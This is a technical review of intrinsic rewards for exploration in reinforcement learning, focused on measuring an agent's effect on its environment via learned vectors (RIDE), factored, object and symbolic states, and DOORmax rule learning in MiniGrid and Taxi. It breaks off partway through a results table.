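# Measuring an agent's effect on its environment with objects and symbols in reinforcement learning

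## What it means to measure an agent's effect

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It works poorly when rewards are very rare, because the agent has almost nothing to learn from. One remedy is to reward the agent for changing its environment, for example by lifting an object, pushing a box or opening a door, whether or not the task itself rewards those changes. The learning algorithm must then measure how much the agent changed the environment, and the result depends on how the algorithm describes the environment. Most systems use a neural network to compute a vector from what the agent sees, and measure change as the distance between two such vectors. The alternative is to describe the environment as objects, relations or named facts, so that a program can identify what changed.

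### States, actions and reward

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. At step t the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ; the environment moves to sₜ₊₁ and returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

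return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A sparse reward is a task reward that arrives only after a long correct sequence of actions. In DoorKey, a task in the grid-world suite MiniGrid, the agent starts in a room with a key, separated from the goal by a wall with a locked door, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that this is hard because the pick-up action has an effect only in the few states where the agent faces the key, and the open action works only in the one state where the agent holds the key and faces the door. The problem is worse in larger games such as Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that also begins with a key. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds that key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

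An intrinsic reward is a reward that the learning algorithm computes itself and adds to the task reward to encourage exploration. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, write the sum in the common form, with a weight w that the designer sets:

rₜ = rₜ(task) + w · rₜ(intrinsic)

Adding a bonus to the task reward changes the problem, so the best policy for the combined reward may not be the best policy for the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore argues for bonuses that are strong early in training and fade to zero once the agent has learned the local dynamics.

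### Counts, prediction error and random networks

The oldest standard bonus is based on visit counts. If the agent has taken action a in state s a total of N(s, a) times, it receives β/√N(s, a), so the bonus on the fourth visit is half the bonus on the first, and on the hundredth it is a tenth. The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average shrinks at that rate. A global count covers all training so far, while an episodic count restarts with each episode, or attempt at the task. Both kinds stop working when states hardly ever recur, as with camera images. Global counts work especially badly in procedurally generated environments, which build a new layout for every episode, because the agent seldom meets the same state in two different episodes. An episodic count can still register returns to a state within one episode. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic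 Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count, using a model that assigns a probability to each image. If an image's probability rises from ρ to ρ′ after the model is trained on it once more, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 0.25 to 0.40 gives 1, which indicates an almost new image, while a rise from 0.25 to 0.26 gives 18.5, which indicates a familiar one. An agent trained with this method learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero.

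*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduces the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards an agent for surprise, measured as prediction error. A network turns each state into a feature vector φ(s), and a forward model predicts φ(sₜ₊₁) from φ(sₜ) and the action. The intrinsic reward is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and actual φ(sₜ₊₁). If the model predicted raw pixels instead, the agent would get stuck in front of anything unpredictable, such as leaves moving in a breeze. ICM therefore learns its features by training an inverse model to predict the action from φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and the leaves don't help with that prediction. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it. The inverse model gives the network a clear reason to encode what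 the agent controls, but much less reason to encode a car that somebody else is driving towards the agent.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced a year later, computes its reward without using the agent's action. One network with random, frozen weights maps each observation to a vector, and a second network trains on the observations the agent has seen to reproduce that vector. The second network's error serves as a bonus reward, which is high for unfamiliar observations and low for familiar ones. Because the target is a fixed function of the observation, a random event like a coin flip can't keep the error high forever, as it can when a model has to predict what happens next. In the 2018 experiments, RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 without a bonus, 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state, and 4,753 for an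 average human. The agent with the next-state bonus oscillated between two rooms because the game randomly repeated actions, which made the outcome of each step near the boundary unpredictable. The RND agent had difficulty managing keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door and is used up in the process, and finishing the level requires leaving two easy doors shut. The RND agent rarely did this, since its bonus depends on how unfamiliar the screen is and doesn't account for what a key can still open.

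### What changed, who caused it, and whether it matters

Counts and RND measure how new a state is, and ICM measures how surprising a transition is. A reward for effects has to start from the difference between two states. In *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Corcoll and Vicente (2020) write a state as a vector of whole numbers and call s′ − s the total effect of a step. The total effect includes every change in the environment, whether or not the agent caused it. If the agent lifts a key while a monster steps left, the total effect contains both changes.

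Whether the agent caused the change is a question about what would have happened otherwise. The obvious comparison is with doing nothing, and it fails in a simple case. An agent that stands still while an enemy walks up to it loses health because it chose to stand still, yet the comparison of standing still with standing still comes out at zero. Corcoll and Vicente instead compare the outcome with the most common outcome over all available actions:

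controlled effect = change under the chosen action − most common change over all actions

Suppose an agent faces a key and has five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up and toggle (which opens doors). Moving forward changes nothing because the key blocks the way, and toggling a key does nothing either. The other three actions each change something different, so the most common outcome is no change, and the whole change from picking up the key counts as the agent's effect. If a monster steps left whatever the agent does, that step is part of every outcome, so subtracting the most common outcome removes it. From here on, "effect" means the part of the difference between the states before and after an action that the action caused.

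A year later, *Did I do that?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) replaced the most common outcome with the average outcome. If the five actions are weighted equally, "agent has key" rises by 0.2 on average, so picking up has an effect of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Turning left has an effect of 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, even though it does nothing to the key. The agent takes only one action at a time, so both versions use a neural network to estimate the unobserved outcomes of the other actions.

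Corcoll and colleagues also separate what an agent could change from what it did change. An agent beside a box could push it. If that possibility alone earned a reward, the agent would collect it at almost every step without touching anything. They also question whether predicting actions, which is how ICM learns its features, captures everything the agent affects. When an agent pushes a box to the right, its own new position already reveals the action, so the network can ignore the box. In their experiment with a randomly moving spider, a rival model predicted the agent's action with 88% accuracy but still failed to mark the pixels the agent controlled. They suspect the way this model concentrates its attention caused the failure, so the experiment supports their doubt less strongly than the box argument does. The problem is smaller for keys, because a network can hardly distinguish "pick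 up" from "toggle" without detecting that the key has gone.

An agent can cause a real change that is useless. For example, an agent that repeatedly picks up a key and drops it has a real effect each time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a version of this problem for a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, or plays with it, which keeps the display live but reveals nothing. The live display responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. Under the paper's count bonus, every optimal policy skips the inspection when the scoring period is at least 64 steps. A reward for surprising observations leads to the same choice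 at any discount factor below 1, and so does empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

The agent presses the button and the button changes the digit, so this behaviour would pass a test that checked only whether something changed and whether the agent caused it. The three researchers built this single environment to make the point, and they analyse agents that maximise each reward perfectly, which trained agents do not. They also judge an effect's worth by the evidence it gives about how the environment works. Somebody who wants a door open will value the key for a different reason, and neither standard follows from the size of the change.

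### One key, four descriptions

How well a bonus works depends heavily on how the algorithm defines a state. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four bonuses in MiniGrid and found that state counts led to the best exploration when the agent received low-dimensional observations. With colour images, the same bonus did far worse, mostly because the agent had trouble learning a usable representation.

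A MiniGrid state is a table of numbers. Each cell holds three codes, one for the object in it, one for the object's colour and one for its condition, such as open, closed or locked (*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, 2026). In DoorKey the agent sees a window of 7 × 7 cells, or 147 numbers. Subtracting one table from another shows which cells changed, but the size of the difference means little because the gap between "key" and "empty" depends on the order in which a programmer listed the objects. The next four descriptions are different ways to improve on subtraction.

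A learned representation is a vector that a neural network produces from an observation. Its coordinates have no assigned meaning. For example, ICM (2017) uses a vector with 288 coordinates.

A factored state splits the state into separate variables. For a grid with one key and one door, *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer* (2025) uses the agent's row and column and two true-or-false variables, hasKey and doorOpen.

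A state can be further organised into objects with attributes. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) defines classes such as Taxi or Wall, gives each class a list of attributes, and treats the state as the attribute values of all objects together. What holds for one object of a class holds for the others, so a second wall needs no new rules. A change is then an operation on one attribute, such as adding 1 to the taxi's x-coordinate. The paper also builds a learning system on this representation. *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (Keramati, Whang and colleagues, 2018) keeps the scheme and adds a function that returns 1 when two objects interact and 0 otherwise. Two objects interact when one's state affects the other's next state, as in contact or unlocking. The paper makes the strong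 assumption that this function is known in advance.

A symbolic state describes the environment as a set of relational facts, such as holding(agent, key). The notation comes from automated planning, where an operator lists the facts that must hold before an action and the facts that the action makes true or false. *SPOTTER* (2020) combines planning with reinforcement learning in MiniGrid, and its planning model has facts for holding an object, having free hands, standing next to something and facing it, and a door being open, closed or locked.

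In this example, the agent stands in column 1, row 2, facing right, with a key in the next cell and a locked door elsewhere in the wall. It then picks up the key. The four numbers in the learned vector are invented for illustration; a real vector would have hundreds.

| Description | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | (0.2, −0.9, 0.7, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.7, −0.7) | (0.3, 0.4, 0, −1.2), length 1.3 |
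| Factored state | column 1, row 2, facing right, hasKey = false, doorOpen = false | column 1, row 2, facing right, hasKey = true, doorOpen = false | hasKey: false → true |
| Objects with attributes | Agent: column 1, row 2. Key: column 2, row 2, held = false. Door: locked = true | Agent: column 1, row 2. Key: column 1, row 2, held = true. Door: locked = true | Key.held: false → true; Key.column: 2 → 1 |
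| Relational facts | handsfree(agent), nexttofacing(agent, key), locked(door) | holding(agent, key), locked(door) | added: holding(agent, key); deleted: handsfree(agent), nexttofacing(agent, key) |

Measuring the vector difference gives a single number, 1.3. Turning on the spot might also produce 1.3, so the number alone may not distinguish turning from picking up the key. The same pick-up may score differently later, because the network that computes the vector is usually still training. However, the vector can register changes for which nobody wrote a predicate, so nobody had to decide beforehand that keys matter.

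The facts describe an event the same way each time it happens, but the number of changes depends on the representation. One pick-up counts as one change in the factored state, two among the objects (because this version lets a carried key share its carrier's position) and three among the facts. SPOTTER's operator for unlocking a door likewise changes three facts, adding that the door is open and deleting that it is closed and that it is locked, though a person would call this one event. A reward that counts changed facts therefore depends partly on the vocabulary used to describe the environment. A designer can remove redundant facts or weight them, but the measure then depends partly on the designer's judgement.

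Unlike the vector, symbols can indicate whether a change is worth seeking and specify what should stay the same. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a rule for DoorKey that recommends toggling a door if it is locked and the agent carries a key of the same colour. Because carrying the key is a condition of the rule, a program that has the rule can work out that picking up the key helps the agent open the door and turning on the spot does not. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, Lee, Katz and colleagues (2022) call the facts that an operator should leave unchanged its frame. They designed an intrinsic reward that penalises an agent for changing these facts while it learns to carry out the operator. For "pick up key", the frame includes the fact that the door is locked.

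Measuring effects with symbols requires grounding, the link between a symbol and the sensory data that make it true. Lee and colleagues include it in their definitions as a function from environment states to planning states. In MiniGrid, a few lines of code can compute this function by looking up the grid cells. For a robot with a camera, someone has to build the function or the robot has to learn it, and errors in the function produce false effects. For example, if a detector misses a key in one frame, the key's apparent disappearance is counted as an effect.

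### Where effects fit among intrinsic rewards

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, sorted 24 intrinsic objectives into three families and tested them in the same system. Nine are curiosity objectives, which reward prediction error, uncertainty or progress in prediction. Four are what they call entropy objectives, which reward coverage, meaning visits to states unlike those already seen. Eleven are competency objectives, which reward an agent's ability to bring about distinguishable outcomes. ICM and RND both count as curiosity here, as they do in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026). The boundaries between these families are not sharp. Raileanu and Rocktäschel had earlier discussed RND alongside visit counts because it aims to reward novel states.

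None of the 24 objectives rewards an agent simply for how much changed between one state and the next. The nearest is a skill-learning method that rewards movement through feature space, but only in the direction of a skill the agent has been assigned. An effect-based reward depends on transitions, as most curiosity rewards do, but the agent still receives it for changes it predicted perfectly. It is most similar to competency, since both depend on what actions bring about, especially when the measure checks that the agent caused the change. However, it does not require a repertoire of distinguishable outcomes, so opening one door once is enough to receive the reward. Dividing the reward by a visit count also adds some incentive for coverage.

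The comparison also shows that the older bonuses remain competitive. Keller and colleagues let each agent explore without a task, then measured how much the predictive model it had built helped with a later task. Curiosity was the strongest family overall. Averaged over nine settings, RND improved later performance by 20.1% of what an agent trained on the task itself achieved, ICM by 12.8%, and a plainer prediction error without ICM's special features by 17.7%. Never Give Up, which multiplies RND's novelty by novelty within the episode, had the best result in Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools. It scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. Progress in Craftax consists largely of changes to objects, so the game would have been a natural place to try a reward for effects. RIDE, which has existed since 2020, is an obvious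 candidate because it rewards the agent for the distance between consecutive learned vectors.

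## RIDE and distance in a learned representation

RIDE (Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration) gives an agent an intrinsic reward for each step that changes its learned representation of the environment. Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed it in 2020 for procedurally generated environments, where global counts work badly. RIDE trains the same networks as ICM but computes a different reward from them.

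### How RIDE computes the reward

As in ICM, an embedding network turns each state into a vector φ(s), a forward model predicts the next vector and an inverse model predicts the action. The errors of both models train the embedding network. As Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) explain in *Sensorimotor World Models*, training with the forward model alone could lead the embedding network to map every state to the same vector. Prediction would then be perfect, but every distance would be zero. The inverse model prevents this because identical vectors contain no information about the action.

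RIDE ignores the forward model's error, which ICM rewards, and pays the agent for the distance between the vectors of consecutive states:

intrinsic reward = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N(sₜ₊₁)

Here N(sₜ₊₁) is the episodic count of the new state, which is 1 on the first visit. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that picking up a key moves the vector by 1.3. The first pick-up in an episode earns a reward of 1.3. If the agent drops the key and picks it up again from the same place, it returns to a state it has already visited, so the second pick-up earns 1.3/√2 = 0.92 and the fourth earns 0.65. The reward keeps shrinking with each repeat but never reaches zero, and a hundred pick-ups would earn about 24 in total, compared with 130 without the count.

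The agent's reward must not train the embedding network. If it did, the easiest way to raise the reward would be to spread the vectors further apart. Doubling every coordinate would double the intrinsic reward without changing what the agent does. RIDE therefore uses a separate policy network with its own representation of the state. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also tried sharing one representation between the two, which worked badly. When they used distances between raw observations instead, the agent solved none of their tasks.

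### Results in MiniGrid

The main experiments used three kinds of MiniGrid task. In MultiRoom, the agent opens a series of doors to reach a goal in the last room. In KeyCorridor, it finds a key in one room and uses it to reach a ball behind a locked door. In ObstructedMaze, the keys are inside boxes. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained every agent with IMPALA, a standard learning algorithm, and compared RIDE with a count bonus, RND, ICM and the task reward alone. They trained each method five times with different random seeds.

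RIDE learned fastest on every task and was the only method to solve the hardest ones. Plain IMPALA learned nothing. After 100 million training steps in a maze of twelve rooms, the RIDE agent had reached the goal, the count agent had explored about half the maze, and the RND and ICM agents were still in the first two rooms.

In other runs, agents trained without any task reward for 50 million steps in a chain of ten rooms, with 200 steps per episode. When the maze was the same in every episode, RIDE reached the tenth room, the count bonus and RND the ninth, and ICM the sixth. When every episode had a new maze, RIDE still explored all ten rooms, while the count bonus reached only the fourth, RND the third and ICM the second. RIDE had no such advantage in two games with fixed layouts. On the first level of Super Mario Bros., agents learned about equally well with any of the bonuses or none,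 and in a navigation task in the shooter game Doom, RIDE and ICM performed equally well.

In *BeBold*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) reran the MiniGrid comparison on twelve tasks, with four runs per method. RIDE solved six of them, more than any other existing method they tested, and scored zero on the rest. But some baselines did better than in the original experiments. Plain IMPALA matched RIDE's 0.91 on the smallest KeyCorridor task, and RND matched its 0.95 on the easiest ObstructedMaze task. RIDE's original lead on those two tasks may therefore be partly due to how well the baselines happened to train. RIDE kept its lead in MultiRoom, where the other existing methods all scored zero. The BeBold method, which rewards an agent for crossing from familiar states into unfamiliar ones, solved all twelve tasks.

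Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, raised another problem with such comparisons. RIDE divides its reward by an episodic count, but the ICM and RND agents had no such count, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring distance. In Raileanu and Rocktäschel's tests, an episodic count alone solved none of the tasks, and RIDE without the count failed on the hardest one, so RIDE needs both the distance and the count. Those tests do not show whether distance would still beat prediction error if both used the count.

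### What the agent earns for each action

Raileanu and Rocktäschel recorded the average intrinsic reward that trained agents received for each type of action over 100 episodes in a seven-room maze. The last two columns divide the reward for opening a door by the rewards for moving and turning.

| Method | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning | Door ÷ forward | Door ÷ turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
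| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The ratios matter more than the raw numbers because each method has its own scale. With RND and ICM, opening a door earned about as much reward as any other action. With RIDE, it earned nearly seven times as much as turning, even though turning changes almost everything in the agent's view. The learned distance therefore depends on more than how many cells changed.

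It is less clear that the agent earned the extra reward for changing an object. A closed door in MiniGrid blocks the view, so opening it also reveals part of the next room, and the rewards in the table could reflect either effect. The RIDE agent also earned high rewards for entering new rooms, which changes only the agent's position. Picking up a key is a better test because it changes an object without revealing a room. In ObstructedMaze, RIDE gave 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key and 0.0003 for actions that did not involve objects. The order is as expected, but the gaps are small, and the values have only one significant digit, so the true ratios could be quite different.

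An agent can also earn most of its reward from walking, even when the reward per door is high. At the rates in the table, opening six doors earns 0.29 and taking thirty steps forward earns 0.54. *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behavior in large mazes. Agents with this kind of reward spent most of each episode moving from cell to cell, collecting reward for changes in their limited view, and ran out of time before reaching the goal.

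### Does the representation keep only what the agent can influence?

Raileanu and Rocktäschel argue that training gives the embedding network no incentive to encode things the agent cannot influence, so a distracting object should earn the agent no reward. Ivashkov and colleagues tested the same pair of models on simple images and found some support for this. In one test, the agent's actions moved one dot while a second dot moved at random. The embedding vectors had 64 coordinates but varied in only two independent directions, which matched the position of the controlled dot. They left out the random dot because it didn't help the inverse model identify the action and the forward model couldn't predict it, so encoding it would only have added error.

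This reasoning applies to unpredictable distractions. A clock hand that turns at a constant speed is easy to predict, so keeping it in the vector adds almost nothing to the forward model's error, and training does little to remove it. Ivashkov and colleagues also warn that if an agent's habits link its actions to something it doesn't control, the network may encode that thing because it helps identify the action. This could affect RIDE, which trains on the actions its current policy chooses.

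The usual test for distraction is the noisy television, a source of endless random change that can trap a surprise-seeking agent. Raileanu and Rocktäschel built one from a ball that takes a random colour whenever the agent chooses a particular action. ICM's performance dropped, the count bonus needed more training, and RIDE still solved the task. But because the agent's action causes the colour change, a new colour helps the inverse model identify the action, so training favours an embedding that encodes the ball. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a television the agent could switch to a random channel drastically slowed a curiosity agent with inverse-model features.

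RIDE's episodic count may also explain its success. MiniGrid has only six colours, so an agent standing by the ball soon sees every version of the scene, and its reward for each further change shrinks. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) also cites the RIDE experiments as evidence that counts can help agents avoid noisy televisions. A screen with thousands of pictures would be a harder test, because each picture's count would stay low for much longer.

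The representation can also keep too little. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) applied RIDE to factored states in the game Breakout and in a task where a robot arm pushes a block. The inputs listed every object separately, but the representation quickly shrank to the minimum needed to identify the action. In Breakout, RIDE scored 92.5 against 85.6 for the same learner without a bonus, a difference within the variation between runs. In the block task, RIDE failed. The paper suggests that the agent could earn enough intrinsic reward by moving the gripper without touching the block, and that the reward faded because the next vector became easy to predict. The second explanation fits ICM better, since RIDE's reward doesn't depend on prediction error.

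Ivashkov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. They trained a linear model to recover facts about the scene from the vector, and it recovered 99% of the variation in the agent's position but only 66% of the variation in the block's orientation. When the vector came from a different training method, one without an inverse model, the figure for orientation was 93%. This fits the box argument of Corcoll and colleagues, since the agent's own movement usually reveals the action.

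A network may even give the same vector to two states that differ in important ways. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) gives an example in which an inverse model can still identify every action when two states are merged this way, but an agent that relies on the merged representation gets only half the best possible return. RIDE's policy has its own representation, so it would avoid this drop in return. But RIDE would measure no distance between the merged states, so the agent would get no intrinsic reward for moving from one to the other. The example leaves out RIDE's forward model, which might keep the two states' vectors different.

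RIDE's original results in MiniGrid came from inputs that gave number codes for each visible cell. This made the job easier because a programmer had already labelled the objects. When Gupta and colleagues gave RIDE colour images instead, it scored zero on five of nine tasks. They then kept RIDE's formula but took the vectors from CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained to match pictures with captions. The score rose from zero to 0.90 on KeyCorridor and to 0.96 on ObstructedMaze. The distance formula can therefore work with images, but its performance depends heavily on the representation.

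### What a distance leaves out

In the earlier example, length alone could not distinguish picking up a key from turning. Changes to different objects can also have the same length. If picking up the key changes the vector by (0.3, 0.4, 0, −1.2) and opening a door changes it by (1.2, 0, 0.5, 0), both changes have length 1.3 and RIDE rewards them equally. Opening two different doors can also produce changes of different lengths, although a person would call both events the same kind of change.

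The direction of the change contains more information than its length, and a program could try to group changes by direction. But the directions can shift as the network trains, and the groups might correspond to actions instead of objects. In the dot experiments of Ivashkov and colleagues, the change in the vector depended almost entirely on the action and hardly on the dot's position. If that held in MiniGrid, using a key on a red door and on a blue door would produce similar changes, but toggling a door and toggling a box might too.

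Distances from different networks are not comparable either. The intrinsic reward for opening a door was 0.0490 in the seven-room maze, 0.0116 in the twelve-room maze and 0.0005 in ObstructedMaze, a hundredfold range. Raileanu and Rocktäschel set the weight of the intrinsic reward to 0.1 for some tasks and 0.5 for others. A designer therefore can't fix the reward for opening a door in advance.

### Effects on the agent's final behaviour

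Opening a door still changes the vector after the agent has done it a million times. Zhang and colleagues objected that rewards for state differences therefore never fade, so the agent may learn a policy that doesn't maximise the task reward. Dividing by an episodic count doesn't solve this, because the count restarts with every episode. Raileanu and Rocktäschel regard the lasting reward as an advantage. In the twelve-room maze, the other bonuses became very small early in training, while RIDE's bonus still guided the agent after 100 million steps.

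In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much intrinsic rewards change what trained agents do. They tested ICM, a count bonus and a reward for choosing actions less predictably, with ten runs of each in five MiniGrid layouts. They did not test RIDE. They recorded the share of its time each agent spent in each cell and added up the absolute differences from an agent trained without an intrinsic reward. If one agent splits its time equally between cells A and B and another between A and C, the difference is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The measure ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for agents that share no cells.

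On the four layouts for which they report this measure, the three bonuses gave differences between 0.27 and 0.99. ICM's difference was 0.31 in a small DoorKey room and 0.76 in a layout with four rooms. Some of the difference is probably ordinary variation, since two agents trained without a bonus would also differ. The changes weren't always harmful. In the small DoorKey room, every agent with ICM or the count bonus learned the task, while two of the ten without a bonus never did. In the four-room layout, all three bonuses lowered the average task reward, apparently because the agents kept exploring instead of going to the goal.

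The researchers also tried a correction, Generalized Reward Matching, which guarantees in theory that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. It didn't reliably bring agents closer to the baseline within the available training time, and with ICM in the small DoorKey room the difference rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Their measure covers only where agents spend time, so an agent that repeatedly picks up and drops a key would look the same as one that stands still in the same cell.

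Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found a much larger effect with a different intrinsic reward. The agents had simulated needs that grew over time, and they earned reward for relieving them. When Metoyer added an easy action that reset the needs, only 2 of 80 agents solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Solving the task would have earned more than any amount of resetting, so the agents were not maximising their combined reward. They had learned to use an easy source of reward before learning the better one. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents solved the task in every run. A light switch would give a RIDE agent a similarly easy source of reward, although the episodic count would reduce the reward for each further flick.

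### The proposed improvements

Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggested that later methods should distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, so that agents act safely and ignore useless changes. Research on side effects addresses safety by penalising unwanted changes. In one test where large changes were harmful, RIDE agents learned to avoid moving obstacles, even though chasing them would have earned a large intrinsic reward. But the task already penalised collisions, because hitting an obstacle deducted a point and ended the episode. Without such a penalty, RIDE cannot distinguish a harmful change, such as breaking a vase, from a useful one, such as opening a door.

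They also proposed looking at longer-term effects. RIDE compares only consecutive states, so the reward for picking up a key doesn't include the door that the key will later open. A third proposal was to encourage different kinds of change, so that an agent that has opened ten doors might get more reward for picking up its first key than for opening an eleventh door. This requires a way to decide when two changes are of the same kind, which the distance alone doesn't provide. C-BET later pursued a related idea by rewarding rare changes.

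The RIDE paper also suggested using symbolic information to measure or describe the agent's impact, which would give every unlocking the same label. In MiniGrid, the codes in RIDE's input already contained much of the information needed for this. RIDE's embedding network turned those codes into an unlabeled vector, and the reward kept only the length of the change in that vector.

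## Effects written as rules over objects and relations

One way to decide whether two changes are of the same kind is to write each effect as a rule, which states that an action changes particular attributes or facts under a certain condition. For example, if the agent faces a locked door and carries the matching key, toggling the door unlocks it. Two changes are of the same kind if the same rule covers both, and a change that no rule predicts is new. Most systems with such rules use them to choose what to try next instead of rewarding the agent for each change. These systems are forms of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to plan.

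### How DOORmax learns a rule

The object-oriented decision process that Diuk and colleagues introduced in 2008 describes a state by the attributes of its objects. Their main example is Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. From the attributes, a program computes seven true-or-false terms: whether the taxi touches a wall to the north, south, east or west (four terms), whether it is on the passenger's cell, whether it is on the destination, and whether the passenger is inside. In that order, the terms form the string 1001001 when there are walls to the north and west and the passenger is inside. A condition specifies which terms must be true and which must be false for a particular change to occur. The terms don't include the taxi's coordinates, so a rule about walls applies everywhere on the grid.

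The learning algorithm, DOORmax, starts without rules. When an action changes an attribute, DOORmax records the change together with the current string. If the same change happens again under a different string, DOORmax merges the two strings and puts a star wherever they differ. Suppose the taxi drives east once when the string is 1001001 and once when it is 1000001, and its x-coordinate rises by 1 both times. The merged condition is 100*001, which means a wall to the west makes no difference.

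DOORmax also has to work out which operation took place. A move from x = 2 to x = 3 could mean "add 1" or "set to 3". The next move, from 3 to 4, fits "add 1" again but needs a new assignment, "set to 4". Once the assignments conflict under the same condition, or their number exceeds a preset limit, DOORmax discards assignments as an explanation for that action and attribute.

If an action changes nothing, DOORmax stores the whole string as a failure and predicts no change when exactly that string recurs. When neither a rule nor a stored failure applies, or when two rules conflict, DOORmax treats the outcome as unknown. The planner then assumes that the action leads to a state with the highest possible reward, so the agent seeks out the chance to try it. This assumption, taken from the 2002 algorithm R-max, works like an intrinsic reward for testing rules and disappears once the outcome is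 known.

With n terms and at most k different effects, DOORmax meets at most nk + k + 1 unpredicted changes for each action, attribute and type of operation. This limit holds because every merge turns at least one term into a star, and a condition has only n terms. For seven terms and one effect, the limit is nine. The limit doesn't include failures, and in the worst case the agent sees exponentially many of them before its first success.

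These rules describe what follows an action, whether or not the action caused it. If a monster steps left on every turn, DOORmax learns that driving north moves the monster left, and learns the same for every other action. A program can detect that the monster moves regardless of the action by comparing the rules for different actions. Corcoll and Vicente's method of subtracting the most common outcome would need no extra network here, because the rules already predict what would have followed each action.

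### Learning to unlock a door from four transitions

Suppose an agent tries the toggle action four times, each time in a layout with one locked door. The program computes four terms, two of which turn out to be irrelevant.

| Transition | Faces the door | Has the matching key | Door is red | Wall on the left | String | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | 1011 | no change |
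| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1111 | door unlocks |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | 1100 | door unlocks |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes | 0111 | no change |

After transition 1, DOORmax stores 1011 as a failure. From transition 2, it learns a rule that is too narrow because it requires a red door and a wall on the left. Transition 3 produces the same effect without either, so DOORmax merges the conditions into 11**, which requires the agent to face the door and have the key. After transition 4, DOORmax adds 0111 to the failures.

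Of the sixteen possible strings, the rule covers four and the stored failures cover two, which leaves ten unknown. DOORmax generalises from successes but not from failures, so the agent may still try toggling without a key beside a blue door, although a person would expect this to fail. The agent needs extra steps as a result, but the algorithm avoids predicting an effect in situations unlike those it has seen.

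Many other rule learners start with the simplest rule and add conditions when it fails. Such a learner could conclude from transitions 2 and 3 alone that toggling always unlocks the door. It would then learn from transition 1 that the agent needs the key, and from transition 4 that the agent must face the door. Failures are as useful to these learners as successes, so an agent benefits from trying actions that fail.

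### Results in Taxi and Pitfall

Diuk and colleagues compared DOORmax with a version of R-max for factored states that was given the dependencies between variables in advance. They counted the steps each algorithm took to learn the best policy from six test positions and averaged the counts over 100 runs.

| Algorithm | 5 × 5 grid, 500 states | 10 × 10 grid, 7,200 states | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
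| DOORmax | 529 steps | 821 steps | 1.55 times |
| Factored R-max | 1,676 steps | 19,866 steps | 11.85 times |

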